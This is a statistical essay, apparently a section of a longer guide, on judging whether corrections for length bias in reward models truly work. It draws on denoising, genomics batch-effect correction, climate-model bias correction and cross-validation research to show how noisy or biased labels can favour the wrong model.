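The variance split counts a difference between pairs as shared if annotators agree on it, whether or not they are right. A common preference for long answers therefore counts as signal. Suppose that, of the 0.40 shared variance in the example, 0.25 reflects quality and 0.15 reflects length, and that the two are unrelated. A model that scores quality perfectly and ignores length then has a correlation of √(0.25/0.60) = 0.65 with the average of three ratings. A model that also reproduces the preference for length reaches 0.82, the noise ceiling. An evaluator who judges quality by distance from the ceiling will choose the biased model.

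Attentive annotators can still overrate length, so attention checks don't detect this bias. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, annotators gave identical responses the highest similarity score in 46 of 48 checks, which shows only that they were paying attention. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports an average pairwise correlation of 0.967 among nine annotators. With agreement that high, noise among the annotators can't explain much of a disagreement with an AI judge, but a mistake shared by all nine could.

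AI judges agree with one another even more than people do. In *TaP*, agreement between AI annotators was above 90%. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) rebuilt its preference pairs using labels from different AI judges. Of 1,220 pairs, 1,119 kept the same preferred response and only 15 reversed. The paper concludes that the pairs are largely robust to the choice of judge. This is good evidence against errors peculiar to one judge, but weak evidence against errors that judges share, which are likely when developers train them on similar text.

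Kay (2022), in *The risk of bias in denoising methods*, makes the general argument with a standard identity:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

In his first illustration, the true value is 2. One instrument gives readings centred on 4 with a variance of 0.3, and another gives readings centred on 2 with a variance of 8. For a single reading, the biased instrument has the smaller mean squared error, 4.3 against 8. Averaging two readings halves the variance but not the bias, so the errors become 4.15 and 4, and the unbiased instrument is slightly more accurate. With 30 readings, the errors are about 4.0 and 0.3. An evaluator who saw only the spread would prefer the biased instrument however many readings were averaged.

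In a simulation, Kay then added noise to a detailed brain scan ten times and used several methods to remove it from each copy. Simple smoothing and a method that smooths less across edges both cut the variance substantially, and their results correlated about equally well with the original scan. But simple smoothing introduced bias by blurring fine structure the same way in every copy, while the other method added almost none. In a second simulation, the method whose results varied least was further from the truth than one whose results varied more. The more accurate method did so well because it assumed the same mathematical form that had generated the data, an advantage it may not have with real data.

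A correction to a reward model can reduce variance in the same misleading way. At the extreme, a reward model that scored answers by counting characters would give identical scores after every retraining. Agreement across seeds is useful, but a team should not treat higher agreement as evidence that the correction worked.

Reward models can tolerate many random errors in their training labels. When Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels at random in four preference data sets, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. Their predicted probabilities moved towards 50% but mostly did not cross it.

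*RiboUnmix* (Martino, Skibinski and colleagues, 2026) examines systematic errors instead, using simulated biological data in which both the truth and the bias are known. Laboratories estimate where ribosomes, the cell's protein-making machines, sit along a strand of RNA by counting sequenced fragments. The team simulated ribosomes on 19,290 human gene sequences, distorted the expected counts with ten known biases, and drew noisy counts at depths of 0.25, 2 and 20 reads per position. Greater depth reduced the counting noise but left the distortions in place. The team also proves that the best predictor of the measurements includes any reproducible distortion, so a model can predict the measurements more accurately by learning the distortion.

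Combining data sets with different distortions helped Martino and colleagues recover the true profile. More data with the same distortions may not help, and a bias common to all the data sets can remain in the result. For preference data, this suggests varying the instructions, layout and kind of annotator between replicates, though any bias that persists through all those changes will still go unnoticed.

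### When replicates can rank corrections

Under certain conditions, noisy replicates can show which correction is closer to the truth, even if nobody has a clean measurement. Joshua Batson and Loïc Royer used this fact in *Noise2Self* (2019), a method for removing noise from images without clean examples. Let t be the true value for a pair, f the model's estimate, and y = t + n a fresh reading with noise n. The average squared distance between estimate and reading is

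average (f − y)² = average (f − t)² − 2 × average (f − t)n + average n²

If the noise in a fresh reading averages zero and is independent of the model's error, the expected squared error measured against that reading is the model's true squared error plus the noise variance. The noise variance is the same for every model, so it doesn't change their order. For example, if two corrections have true errors of 0.20 and 0.15 and the noise variance is 0.60, their measured errors are 0.80 and 0.75. Batson and Royer's method needs only one noisy image, because it predicts each part of the image from the other parts and uses the part left out as the fresh reading. This works if the noise in different parts is independent.

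For preference pairs, y is 1 if the annotator chose the first response and 0 otherwise, and f is the reward model's predicted probability that y is 1. The identity then holds with t as the fraction of annotators who would choose the first response.

Both conditions can fail. If a team tunes a correction on the same labels it later uses for ranking, the model's error is no longer independent of the noise in those labels. Errors shared by several replicates also break independence, and Maier and colleagues found that noise ceilings come out too high when noise is correlated between repetitions.

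Bias violates the condition that errors average zero. If annotators and the original reward model both overrate a long response by 0.5, the model has no measured error beyond the noise. A corrected model that underrates the response by 0.1 differs from the labels by 0.6, so it looks worse. This is the same kind of reversal as with the invented reward models A and B.

### Filtering on a noisy reading

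Noise that averages to zero can also turn into bias if a team uses a noisy measurement to decide which data to keep. The best-studied case is ImageNet-v2, a set of photographs that researchers built by repeating the procedure behind ImageNet, a standard test for image recognition. Models scored 11 to 14 points lower on ImageNet-v2 than on the original. The researchers had tried to match the two sets on selection frequency, the fraction of annotators who agree that a photograph fits its label. They estimated this fraction from about ten annotators per photograph.

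In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) showed photographs from ImageNet and its copy to 40 new annotators each. The copy's builders had measured average selection frequencies of 71% for ImageNet and 73% for the copy. The new figures were 85.2% and 80.7%, so the copy was harder. After correcting for the faulty match, the team estimated that only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of an 11.7-point gap in accuracy remained unexplained.

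The candidates for the copy came from a pool with lower selection frequencies on average, so a high measured frequency in that pool is more likely to be due to chance. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching a pile of fair coins to a pile of rigged coins that always land heads. If every coin is flipped ten times, about one fair coin in a thousand lands heads each time and looks rigged. Ten more flips would show that it is fair, but the first ten can't, because it was selected for landing heads on all of them.

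Matching answers on noisy quality scores can make a reward model look biased toward length when it isn't. Suppose a team uses an AI judge's scores to find pairs of answers with equal quality but different lengths. The long answers have an average true quality of 7 and the short ones 5, and in each group both the true quality and the judge's noise have a variance of 1. The team pairs a long and a short answer that both scored 6. Because the two variances are equal, the best estimate of each answer's true quality is halfway between its score and its group's average, which gives 6.5 for the long answer and 5.5 for the short one. A reward model that prefers the long answer may be right, but the team will record a length bias. Averaging nine independent scores per answer before matching would shrink the estimated difference in true quality from 1 point to 0.2.

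The remedy is to keep one reading out of the selection and use it only for measurement. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did this when it grouped pairs by the strength of preference in the first session and measured agreement in the second. Because the slight preferences were so unstable, it then tested models only on pairs in which people had called one response much better. This filter gives cleaner labels but would be a poor choice for judging a length correction, because a small bonus for length changes the winner mainly when two responses are close, and the filter removes those pairs.

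## Comparing the effect of a correction with the noise

An evaluator who knows how much a measurement varies by itself can check whether a correction changed a reward model's score by more than chance would. With a more complex comparison, the evaluator can also check whether the correction reduced score differences due to features the model should ignore, such as length, without reducing those due to quality.

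### Is the change larger than chance?

In the invented example, reward model A agrees with 75.5% of the held-out labels and its corrected version, B, agrees with 74.5%. Suppose there are 2,000 pairs and the models choose different responses on 20% of them, or 400 pairs. On the rest, both models match the label or both miss it, so the gap comes entirely from those 400 pairs. A matches the label on 210 of them and B on 190.

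If the models agreed with the labels equally often, each disputed pair would be like a coin toss. The difference between wins and losses in 400 tosses has a standard deviation of √400 = 20, which is one point out of 2,000 pairs. In general,

standard error of the gap ≈ √(share of pairs on which the models disagree / number of pairs)

B's one-point deficit is one standard error, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance about a third of the time. With 8,000 pairs, the standard error would fall to half a point, so the same deficit would be two standard errors, roughly the usual threshold for significance.

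A team that wants to detect a one-point gap needs more than 8,000 pairs. With 8,000, the measured gap would be less than two standard errors about half the time. Detecting the gap 80% of the time takes about 16,000 pairs. A correction that changes fewer decisions can be tested with fewer pairs. If the models disagreed on only 5% of pairs, 2,000 would give a standard error of half a point.

Testing both models on the same pairs makes the comparison more precise. If the team scored A on one set of 2,000 pairs and B on another, the standard error would be 1.4 points, and the team would need nearly twice as many pairs per model to match the precision of the paired test. The formula assumes that the pairs are independent. When many pairs share a prompt, the evaluator should resample whole prompts to estimate the error.

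But if annotators overrate length, B is actually the better model, and increasing the sample from 2,000 to 8,000 pairs makes A's inconclusive lead statistically significant.

### Variation between training runs

The paired test treats A and B as fixed. It can show that this copy of B differs from this copy of A, but a team that plans to retrain also needs to know whether the correction would have the same effect with another random seed.

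Moutselos and Maglogiannis (2026), in *Conditioning noise is a free regularizer for LoRA fine-tuning*, study a model that finds blur, air bubbles and other faults in scanned microscope slides. The model learns to reconstruct clean tissue and flags whatever it reconstructs badly. They changed the training by feeding random noise into one of the model's inputs. On 281 slides from another source, an early version of this change raised the F1 score by 0.0073 and the final version by 0.0129. But when they trained the unmodified model three times with different seeds, its F1 score on 24 development slides had a standard deviation of 0.0112.

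Moutselos and Maglogiannis call both gains confirmed because the confidence intervals exclude zero. For the final version, the interval runs from 0.0068 to 0.0201. They calculated the intervals by resampling slides while keeping the trained models fixed, so the intervals don't include variation between seeds. The difference between two single runs of the same method would have a standard deviation of √2 × 0.0112 = 0.016, which is larger than either gain.

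That standard deviation is only a rough guide. It comes from different slides, and with just three runs the true value could plausibly be half as large or six times as large. Other results in the study suggest that the change has a real effect. On small patches of the development slides, all twelve models trained with the modified input separated faulty from clean tissue better than the baseline, by about two to four seed standard deviations. The main uncertainty is how much of the F1 gain on new slides would remain after retraining.

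The study also found that choosing the detection threshold on the same slides used for evaluation inflated F1 by 0.016, again more than either gain. The reported scores therefore use thresholds chosen without the slide being scored. Tuning a length penalty on the held-out pairs used to compare A and B would also inflate B's score.

For reward models, a rough formula combines the two sources of chance:

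standard error ≈ √(share of disagreement / number of pairs + 2 × seed variance / runs per model)

Suppose agreement varies between training runs with a standard deviation of one point. With 2,000 pairs and one run of each model, the standard error of the gap is √(1 + 2) = 1.7 points. With unlimited pairs, it would still be 1.4. With 8,000 pairs and five runs of each model, it falls to 0.8.

A correction applied after training, such as subtracting a length penalty from the scores, takes less compute to test. The team can apply it to several trained copies and compare each with its uncorrected version, which cancels much of the variation between seeds.

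### The signal-to-noise ratio in genomics

A change larger than chance would produce may still be harmful. For example, a correction that pulled every score towards zero would reduce the influence of both length and quality. Biologists have a similar problem with batch effects, which are systematic, non-biological differences between laboratory runs. Removing them can also remove real differences between samples.

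The Quartet Project addresses this with samples from four members of a Chinese family: a father, a mother and their identical twin daughters. Yu, Hou and colleagues measured gene activity in these samples across 21 batches at eight laboratories (*Quartet RNA reference materials improve the quality of transcriptomic data*, 2023). Each batch contained 12 tubes, three from each person. The evaluator can work without knowing the true activity of any gene, because tubes from the same person hold the same material and tubes from different people don't.

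The signal-to-noise ratio for one batch takes four steps:

1. Reduce the thousands of measurements for each tube to two coordinates, using the two directions in which the tubes vary most (principal component analysis). Weight each coordinate by the share of the variation it explains.
2. Average the squared distance between tubes from different people. There are 54 such pairs, and their average is the signal.
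3. Average the squared distance between tubes from the same person. There are 12 such pairs, and their average is the noise.
4. Divide the signal by the noise, take the logarithm to base 10 and multiply by 10, which gives the ratio in decibels.

A signal-to-noise ratio of 0 decibels means that tubes from different people are no further apart than tubes from the same person. The median within a batch was 20.7 decibels, so the average squared distance between tubes from different people was about 117 times that between tubes from the same person. When Yu and colleagues merged two batches without correction, the median fell to between −0.4 and 1.2 decibels, depending on whether the batches differed in date, laboratory, equipment or protocol. They then expressed each gene's activity relative to its average in one twin's tubes from the same batch. This ratio correction raised the medians to between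 12.3 and 14.8 decibels, which correspond to squared distances about 17 to 30 times those between tubes from the same person.

Correlation between replicates would have been a poor guide to this improvement. Genes that are very active in one person tend to be very active in another, so almost any two tubes correlate strongly. Within a batch, the median correlation was 0.965 between replicates and 0.938 between different people. Replicates from different batches correlated at 0.814 to 0.927, less than different people within a batch. After the ratio correction, the correlation between replicates in different batches dropped to between 0.319 and 0.401, but the correlation between different people fell much further, to between 0.072 and 0.093, so the corrected data distinguished people far better. An evaluator who looked only at the correlation between replicates would have rejected the correction.

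A correction can also remove real signal. Lehne, Drong and colleagues (2015), in *A coherent approach for analysis of the Illumina HumanMethylation450 BeadChip*, warn that correlation between replicates may not reveal this. They added artificial differences to measurements of chemical marks on DNA and found that some standard corrections made those differences harder to detect than they were without correction.

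Other formulas also compare distances between and within groups. In *Development and comparison of evaluation metrics for batch correction reveals performance differences*, Laiho, Laitinen and colleagues (2026) tested eight measures on four sets of gene-activity data. They mixed each data set with a corrected version of itself in steps of 10%, then checked whether each measure put the mixtures in the right order. Two simple measures did best overall. The F-score (unrelated to F1) divides distances between groups by distances within them, and the Davies–Bouldin index compares the spread of the groups with the distance between them. When the samples were grouped by batch, both had rank correlations of at least 0.985 with the amount of batch effect. kBET, a more elaborate measure designed for single-cell data, reached only 0.50 and 0.28 on the two single-cell data sets. Another measure, gPCA,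 ranged from −0.74 to 0.96.

Each series ended with data fully corrected by a standard method, ComBat or Harmony. A measure could therefore score well by tracking whatever that method removed, including any real signal. Laiho and colleagues partly addressed this with another series, in which they gradually removed biological differences. The F-score and the Davies–Bouldin index tracked that loss well too. In both series they calculated each measure with the samples grouped first by batch and then by biology, which helps to distinguish a successful correction from one that removes everything.

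### A signal-to-noise ratio for reward models

The same design could test a length correction, though this is a proposal rather than an established method. The groups would be responses to one prompt, and the team would have verified the quality of each response. For example, they could be a correct solution, a solution with one wrong step and a solution that fails from the start. The replicates would be rewrites of each response that change its length but not its quality. A reward model gives each response a single score, so the distance between two responses is the difference between their scores, and the first of the four steps is unnecessary.

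Suppose a prompt has one correct and one wrong answer, each in a short, a medium and a long version. The original reward model adds one point for being correct and one for each step up in length. The table compares this model with three possible corrections and gives the ratio as a plain number, not in decibels.

| Version of the reward model | Points for being correct | Points per step of length | Signal | Noise | Ratio |
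|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 | 2.33 | 2.00 | 1.2 |
| Length effect cut to a fifth | 1 | 0.2 | 1.05 | 0.08 | 13 |
| All scores cut to a fifth | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 1.2 |
| Length effect reversed | 1 | −1 | 2.33 | 2.00 | 1.2 |

If the team measured only the points per step of length, shrinking all the scores by the same factor would look as good as shrinking the length effect alone. But the ratio would not improve, because quality would lose as much influence as length. Reversing the length effect also leaves the ratio unchanged, because squaring hides the direction of an effect, so the team should also report the average score of the long versions minus that of the short ones. Here the reversal changes that difference from +2 to −2.

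In the Quartet study, an older pair of reference samples differed so much that batch effects barely showed in the main direction of variation. Comparing correct solutions with gibberish would probably be too easy a test for a reward model for the same reason, so the groups should differ about as much as the responses the model will have to rank in use. Yu and colleagues also found that the ratio needed at least three groups with two replicates each to distinguish good batches from bad ones.

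They recalculated the ratio with each tube left out in turn. In five batches, leaving out a single tube raised the ratio by more than 6 decibels, or about fourfold, which suggested that one replicate had failed. In the three worst batches, no single tube made much difference, so the fault was probably systematic. Leaving out one rewrite at a time could similarly reveal one that had accidentally changed the answer's quality.

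The method only suits tasks where someone can verify quality without relying on the preferences that may be biased. The ratio correction doesn't carry over directly because it removes an error common to everything in a batch, whereas length usually differs between the two responses in a pair.

### Ratios that rise for the wrong reason

A correction that uses the group labels can raise the ratio without improving the scores. For example, if the scores are pure noise and each response has three rewrites, the expected signal and noise are equal, so their ratio is 1. Moving each score halfway towards its group's average reduces the noise to a quarter of its former value but the signal only to a half. The ratio therefore doubles, although the scores still contain no information about quality.

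Real corrections can do this less obviously. Laiho and colleagues describe the model behind ComBat, in which a measurement is the sum of a baseline, a group effect, a batch effect and noise. ComBat estimates the batch effect and removes it while keeping the estimated group effect. If the user supplies the group labels, chance differences that line up with the groups can become part of the estimated group effect and remain in the corrected data.

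*Correcting batch effects in large-scale multiomics studies using a reference-material-based ratio method* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared seven corrections on the Quartet materials. One of them, surrogate variable analysis, requires the user to specify which group differences to protect. It performed well on several measures, but the comparison doesn't show how much of that was due to the group information the user supplied. The ratio correction also did well, and it only required the user to specify which tubes held the reference material. Yu and colleagues excluded those tubes from the scoring because the correction aligns them across batches by construction.

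A team testing a reward model can fit the correction on some prompts and calculate the ratio on others. It can also shuffle the quality labels, repeat the whole procedure and see how high a ratio arises by chance.

Bias can also raise the ratio. If the team sorts responses into quality groups by its annotators' preferences, longer responses will tend to end up in the better group. A reward model that relies on length will then separate the groups well, and correcting it will lower the ratio. Sorting by verified quality doesn't fully solve the problem. If correct answers are longer and every rewrite keeps the length of the original, length varies between groups but not within them, so it counts as signal, and a model that only counted characters would get a high ratio. Each response therefore needs both short and long rewrites, and each quality group needs the same mix of lengths.

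Even a balanced design can miss an error that affects all replicates alike. One Quartet batch had a signal-to-noise ratio of 16.1 decibels, above the project's threshold of 12. But its measured differences between people correlated at only 0.784 with the reference values, below the cutoff of 0.89. The laboratory had used a kit that removes several very abundant kinds of RNA, which changed the overall profile. The ratio was still high because the replicates agreed and the people were easy to tell apart.

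The hardest case is a design in which the cue and quality never vary separately, which Yu and colleagues created deliberately. In their balanced design, every batch contained a sample from each of three people. In their confounded design, each batch contained samples from only one of them, apart from the reference tubes. After the batch average was subtracted, grouping the samples by similarity recovered the three people perfectly in the balanced design but was close to chance in the confounded one, because each batch average contained the person's own biology and the subtraction removed it. The ratio correction still worked there because every batch contained the reference tubes.

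In *Benchmarking batch-effect correction in clinical bead-based multiplex immunoassays*, Aguirre-Larracoechea, Hurtado-Navarro and colleagues (2026) measured 25 immune proteins in plasma from 127 patients with colorectal cancer. The laboratory ran each sample on only one of three days, with no shared replicates to link the batches. The day accounted for an average of 21% of the variance in one panel of proteins and 36% in the other. Quantile normalisation, which forces the measurements from each day to have the same distribution, reduced both figures to 0.4% or less.

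The method makes the distributions equal by design, so the low figures can't show whether some of the original difference came from the patients. Aguirre-Larracoechea and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and report that the patients' recorded clinical characteristics did not differ significantly between days, which makes a large real difference less likely but doesn't rule one out. They also simulated data with a known real effect. The corrections removed at most 5% of that effect when it was unrelated to the day, but 16% to 22% when it was strongly linked to the day.

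For preference data, equalising the scores of long and short responses carries the same risk if the longer ones are usually better. Before calculating any ratio, the team should count its short good, long good, short bad and long bad responses for each type of prompt. If any combination is missing, the team has to write responses to fill it, because no formula can recover the comparison from the others.

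## Choosing the splits for cross-validation and reading the result

With a single held-out set, a correction may look good or bad because of which pairs ended up in that set. Cross-validation reduces this risk by using every pair as test data. In the k-fold version, a team divides its data into k equal parts, or folds. It trains on all but one fold, tests on the one left out, and repeats this until it has tested on every fold. With 10,000 pairs and five folds, the team trains five models on 8,000 pairs each and gets a test result for all 10,000 pairs.

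Teams usually assign pairs to folds at random, which makes the folds alike, including in their bias. In the example of reward models A and B, annotators wrongly pick the longer answer in 15% of all pairs, so about 15% of the pairs in each fold contain this error. A training method that produces models like A will score about a point higher on average than one that produces models like B, although B is five points more accurate. Even if all the folds agree, they don't provide independent evidence about the bias, because the same annotator habit shaped the labels in each.

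Random folds can still reveal memorisation if the team keeps all pairs with the same prompt in one fold. Otherwise the test fold may contain responses that the model was trained on.

### A test that a useless correction can pass

Climate scientists correct biases too. If a climate model simulates too much rain in a region, they estimate the excess by comparing the simulation with weather records for one period. They subtract the excess from the simulation of a second period and compare the result with the records for that period. Maraun and Widmann (2018), in *Cross-validation of bias-corrected climate simulations is misleading*, use simple algebra to show why this is a poor test of the correction. With subscripts for the two periods,

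estimated bias = simulated₁ − observed₁

remaining bias = (simulated₂ − estimated bias) − observed₂

Substituting the first line into the second and rearranging gives

remaining bias = (simulated₂ − simulated₁) − (observed₂ − observed₁)

The remaining bias is the simulated change minus the observed change, so it doesn't depend on the size of the original bias. If average rainfall rises from 100 to 110 mm in the records and from 130 to 140 mm in the simulation, the correction leaves no bias. It would also leave none if the simulated rainfall rose from 900 to 910 mm, even though a model that is wrong by 800 mm is probably not simulating that region's weather at all.

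Over a few decades, much of the difference between the two changes comes from natural fluctuations, such as slow swings in ocean temperature. A free-running simulation has its own fluctuations, which don't coincide with the real ones, so whether the two changes match depends largely on chance.

Maraun and Widmann demonstrated this with summer rainfall, estimating the bias on 1956–1980 and testing the correction on 1981–2005. They chose two places in Norway where they thought a correction was sensible, because large weather systems bring most of the summer rain there and the climate model simulates those systems well. They also tested corrections that make no sense, matching simulations with records from places on other continents.

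| Simulated rainfall | Rainfall records | Sensible correction? | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Børgefjell, Norway | Same place | Yes | Pass |
| Bodø, Norway | Same place | Yes | Fail |
| Maputo area, Mozambique | Norwegian–Finnish border | No | Pass |
| Belém, Brazil | Northern Portugal | No | Fail |

They chose these cases to show that each outcome can occur, so the table doesn't show how often the test is misleading. They also note that the test is more informative in the tropics, where the main fluctuations last only a few years, so a few decades are enough to average them out.

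The same algebra applies to reward models. Suppose a team estimates how fast scores rise with length in four folds and subtracts this trend from the scores in the fifth. The remaining trend is the fifth fold's original trend minus the trend in the other four. Two climate periods can differ a lot by chance, but random folds of a large preference data set hardly differ. The remaining trend will therefore be close to zero whether the original trend was bias or real quality, and the team can conclude only that it estimated the trend precisely.

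Averaging over the folds hides even more, because, as Maraun and Widmann point out, the remaining biases in the mean always cancel to exactly zero when the folds are of equal size. With two folds, swapping the training and test data reverses the sign of the remaining bias. An evaluator should therefore look at each fold separately.

They advise testing aspects of the simulation that the correction did not adjust, such as how weather develops over time and across a region. For a retrained reward model, one such test is whether it still ranks answers of equal length as well as before. A bias toward length has little effect on the labels of those pairs, so a drop in agreement with those labels suggests that the correction has damaged something else.

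### Training on a biased sample and testing on an unbiased one

Rao, Monteiro and Mourao-Miranda (2017) write in *Predictive modelling using neuroimaging data in the presence of confounds* that ordinary cross-validation is inappropriate for comparing corrections, because the test folds have the same bias as the training folds. They built an experiment that avoids this problem. The task was to predict scores on a dementia test from brain scans, without using the differences between men's and women's brains as a shortcut.

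They started with 400 people whose scores did not differ significantly between men and women, and split them into two halves. From one half they drew four training samples of 100, chosen so that men tended to have higher scores than women. They tested the resulting models on the whole of the other half, where sex and score were unrelated, and then swapped the halves. A second experiment with the same design predicted age from the scans of 272 healthy people, with the hospital where each scan was made as the potential shortcut.

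None of the three corrections beat the uncorrected model in both experiments:

- Giving the model the person's sex or hospital as an extra input made its predictions worse both times.
- Subtracting the average effect of sex or hospital from the scans slightly improved one of two error measures for the dementia scores, but gave the worst predictions of age. It also overcorrected, shifting the errors in the opposite direction to the bias in the training sample.
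- Reweighting the training examples made the samples more balanced, as intended. But the predictions stayed exactly the same for three of the eight training samples in the dementia experiment and six of the eight in the age experiment.

Rao and colleagues would have counted the reweighting as a success if they had checked only the balance of the reweighted samples. Every method predicted better when trained on unbiased samples of similar size, so the bias reduced accuracy and the corrections did not restore it. The samples were small, with at most 100 people and more than 150,000 measurements per scan, and corrections may do better with more data.

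The experiment was possible because the dementia scores and ages were correct and only the mix of people was distorted. If the labels in preference data are wrong, a team can't build an unbiased test set in the same way, because choosing a different mix of pairs doesn't correct the labels.

Rao and colleagues also used a test that works on biased data. They shuffled the dementia scores separately among the men and among the women, retrained and retested the models, and repeated this 500 times. The shuffling preserves the relation between sex and score but breaks any other relation between scan and score. A model that does no better with the real scores than with shuffled ones has learned nothing useful beyond sex, but all of their models did better.

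To adapt this to preference data, a team could record whether the longer or the shorter answer won in each pair, then shuffle these results among pairs with similar differences in length. A reward model trained on the shuffled labels can learn the annotators' preference for length but little else. If a model trained on the real labels is barely more accurate, it relies mostly on length. Retraining a reward model 500 times would take too much compute, but a few shuffles would give a rough estimate of the gap in accuracy. What the real model learned beyond length could still include other biases.

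### Holding out a whole group

Random folds are alike, but a team can make its folds differ by holding out all the pairs from one group at a time.

| Group held out | What may differ from the training data | What probably stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| One team of annotators | Instructions, expertise, pay | Habits that most people share |
| One data source | Kinds of prompt, layout, way of collecting labels | Tastes common to annotators in every source |
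| One response-generating model | Style, and how length relates to quality | The annotators |
| One time period | Guidelines, staff, the models under comparison | Whatever the team never changed |

Holding out a response-generating model means removing from the training data every pair that contains one of its answers. This test is useful when the best model in the data also writes the longest answers. A reward model can then learn to use length to recognize that model's answers, and its accuracy is likely to fall on pairs where length no longer identifies them.

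Suppose that the annotators in the example, who mislabel 30% of the pairs in which the shorter answer is better, make up one group. A second group, of specialists, mislabels only 10% of such pairs. The formula for random mistakes gives these results:

| Agreement with the labels | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 75.5% | 74.5% |
| Specialists | 78.5% | 81.5% |

The ranking reverses, so the team's verdict depends on who labelled the pairs. The team still can't tell which group to believe, because the specialists might undervalue length. The specialists might also have received more prompts for which a short answer is better, which the team can rule out by assigning pairs to the groups at random. In the example, the first group would then pick the longer answer in 65% of pairs and the specialists in 55%. With enough pairs to exclude chance, a difference of that size means that at least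 one group is making mistakes.

If the specialists also mislabelled 30% of the shorter-better pairs, A would beat B by a point in both groups. A would then pass a test on annotators whose labels it never trained on, despite being the worse model.

As the climate algebra shows, holding out groups reveals only the part of a bias that varies between them. Suppose that three groups of annotators give answers an extra 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 points, on average, for every 100 extra words. A team averages the trends from two groups and subtracts the result from the third group's trend. The leftover trends are −0.45, 0 and +0.45 points, depending on which group the team holds out. If every group added a further point per 100 words, the leftovers would be the same, whether that point reflected bias or real quality.

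When the groups share the same bias, passing the test shows only that the correction or model carries over to more data with that bias. The team should check for differences between the groups before starting the extra training runs. If all the groups pick the longer answer equally often on randomly assigned pairs, holding out one of them is unlikely to reveal much about a length correction.

The number of groups also limits what a team can conclude. Four groups of annotators provide only four comparisons, however many pairs each group labelled, and two of the groups may differ for reasons unrelated to length.

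### Fitting, choosing and measuring on separate data

Many corrections have an adjustable strength, such as the number of points that a penalty takes off per character. A team that wants an honest measurement of the result needs three separate parts of its data:

1. Estimate the effect of length on the first part.
2. Apply the correction at several strengths to the second part and choose one.
3. Measure the chosen version on the third part, once.

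An example from marketing shows why the estimate needs its own data. In *Detecting and Mitigating Group Bias in Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, Persson, Bakker and colleagues (2026) study models that predict how strongly each customer will respond to an offer. For each group of customers, such as those in one country, they compare the average prediction with the effect measured in a randomised experiment. They take the difference as the estimated bias and subtract a fraction of it from the model's predictions.

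Suppose the true bias for one country is 0.3 but, by chance, the team estimates it as 0.5. If the team subtracts the full estimate, the bias measured on the same data becomes exactly zero, because the team is subtracting a number from itself. The true bias is now −0.2. A new experiment would reveal this, since its estimate of the remaining bias is right on average.

Because the estimate contains error, it is usually better to subtract only part of it. If b is the true bias and σ is the standard error of its estimate, the fraction that minimises the expected squared error is

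γ = b² / (b² + σ²)

With b = 0.3 and σ = 0.2, the best fraction is 69%. In practice b is unknown, so Persson and colleagues estimate the fraction by resampling the data they used to estimate the bias. They then evaluate the correction on other data.

They tried this on an experiment at the travel site Booking.com, with 18.5 million user sessions in each arm. Subtracting the full estimate reduced the largest upward error for any country from more than four standard deviations to just over one, but increased the largest downward error by nearly one standard deviation. The methods that minimised the expected error also removed most of the upward error, without making the downward error worse.

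Removing bias from group averages did not necessarily improve decisions. In a second application, Persson and colleagues divided 14 million advertising records into one part for training the model, one for estimating its bias and one for measuring profit. Subtracting the full bias estimate reduced profit the most.

In both applications, a randomised experiment provided estimates of the true effect that were right on average. Biased preference labels provide no such benchmark.

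The third part of the data guards against a different mistake, which is trying many settings and reporting the best result as if none of it were luck. *A Bias Correction for the Minimum Error Rate in Cross-Validation* (Tibshirani and Tibshirani, 2009) reports simulations of this effect with two classes of equal size and features unrelated to the classes, so every classifier had a true error rate of 0.5. With 40 cases and 1,000 features, the lowest cross-validated error of one method averaged 0.384 over 100 simulations. Four other methods averaged between 0.43 and 0.50.

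The effect also appeared in real data on gene activity in tumours and healthy tissue. The best setting had a cross-validated error of 4.7% but 8% on separate test samples. Tibshirani and Tibshirani conclude that the problem matters only when features far outnumber cases. With 400 cases and 100 features, the lowest errors in their simulations were between 0.47 and 0.50.

A team that tunes one length penalty on thousands of pairs will therefore probably see little of this optimism. It grows when the team tries many different corrections. If 20 corrections were equally good and their errors on 2,000 pairs were unrelated, the one that scored best would appear nearly two points better than it was. Similar corrections make similar errors, which shrinks the effect, but it could still be as large as the one-point gap between A and B.

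Tibshirani and Tibshirani estimate the optimism without further training, which is useful when data are too scarce for a third part. In each fold, they take the error at the setting that was best overall and subtract the error at the setting that was best in that fold. They average these differences and add the result to the lowest cross-validated error. In the tumour data, this raised the error estimate from 4.7% to 7.4%, close to the test error of 8%. The correction can also overshoot. In one simulation, it raised the estimate to 0.577 when the true error was 0.5.

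Neither this adjustment nor setting aside a third part of the data solves the problem of using biased labels to choose a model. Suppose the team also tries B's correction at half strength, and the model is right on 91% of the pairs where the longer response is better and 77% of the pairs where the shorter one is.

| Strength of the correction | True accuracy | Agreement with the labels |
|---|---|---|
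| None (A) | 80% | 75.5% |
| Half | 84% | 75.9% |
| Full (B) | 85% | 74.5% |

If the team chooses by agreement, it will pick the half-strength version. Testing that version on a fresh third part of the data would confirm its score of 75.9%, and the team would have no sign that a stronger correction was better.

### Choosing a model without labels for the cue

Researchers in image recognition have measured how much worse models perform when they are chosen using biased data. A standard test is Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which most waterbirds appear over water and most land birds over land. A model can do well on average by recognising the background but fail on waterbirds over land. Researchers therefore often report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background the model handles worst.

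Espinosa Zarlenga, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information*, define the "price of unawareness" of a correction as

price of unawareness = best worst-group accuracy among the settings tried / worst-group accuracy of the setting with the highest ordinary validation accuracy

The loss from choosing a model by ordinary accuracy can be measured by dividing the best worst-group accuracy that any setting reached by the worst-group accuracy of the chosen model. A ratio of 1 means no loss. In the experiments, the ratio ranged from 1 to 5.26. For one correction, Just Train Twice, it was 1.36 on Waterbirds. The version chosen by ordinary accuracy was right on 44.5% of the worst group, about the same as a model without any correction, although another setting would have reached roughly 60%.

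They give two reasons for such failures. Models that exploit a bias score well on a validation set that shares it. Networks also tend to learn the shortcut first, and their average accuracy can dip for a while as they unlearn it, so a team that stops training when validation accuracy falls may keep the biased version.

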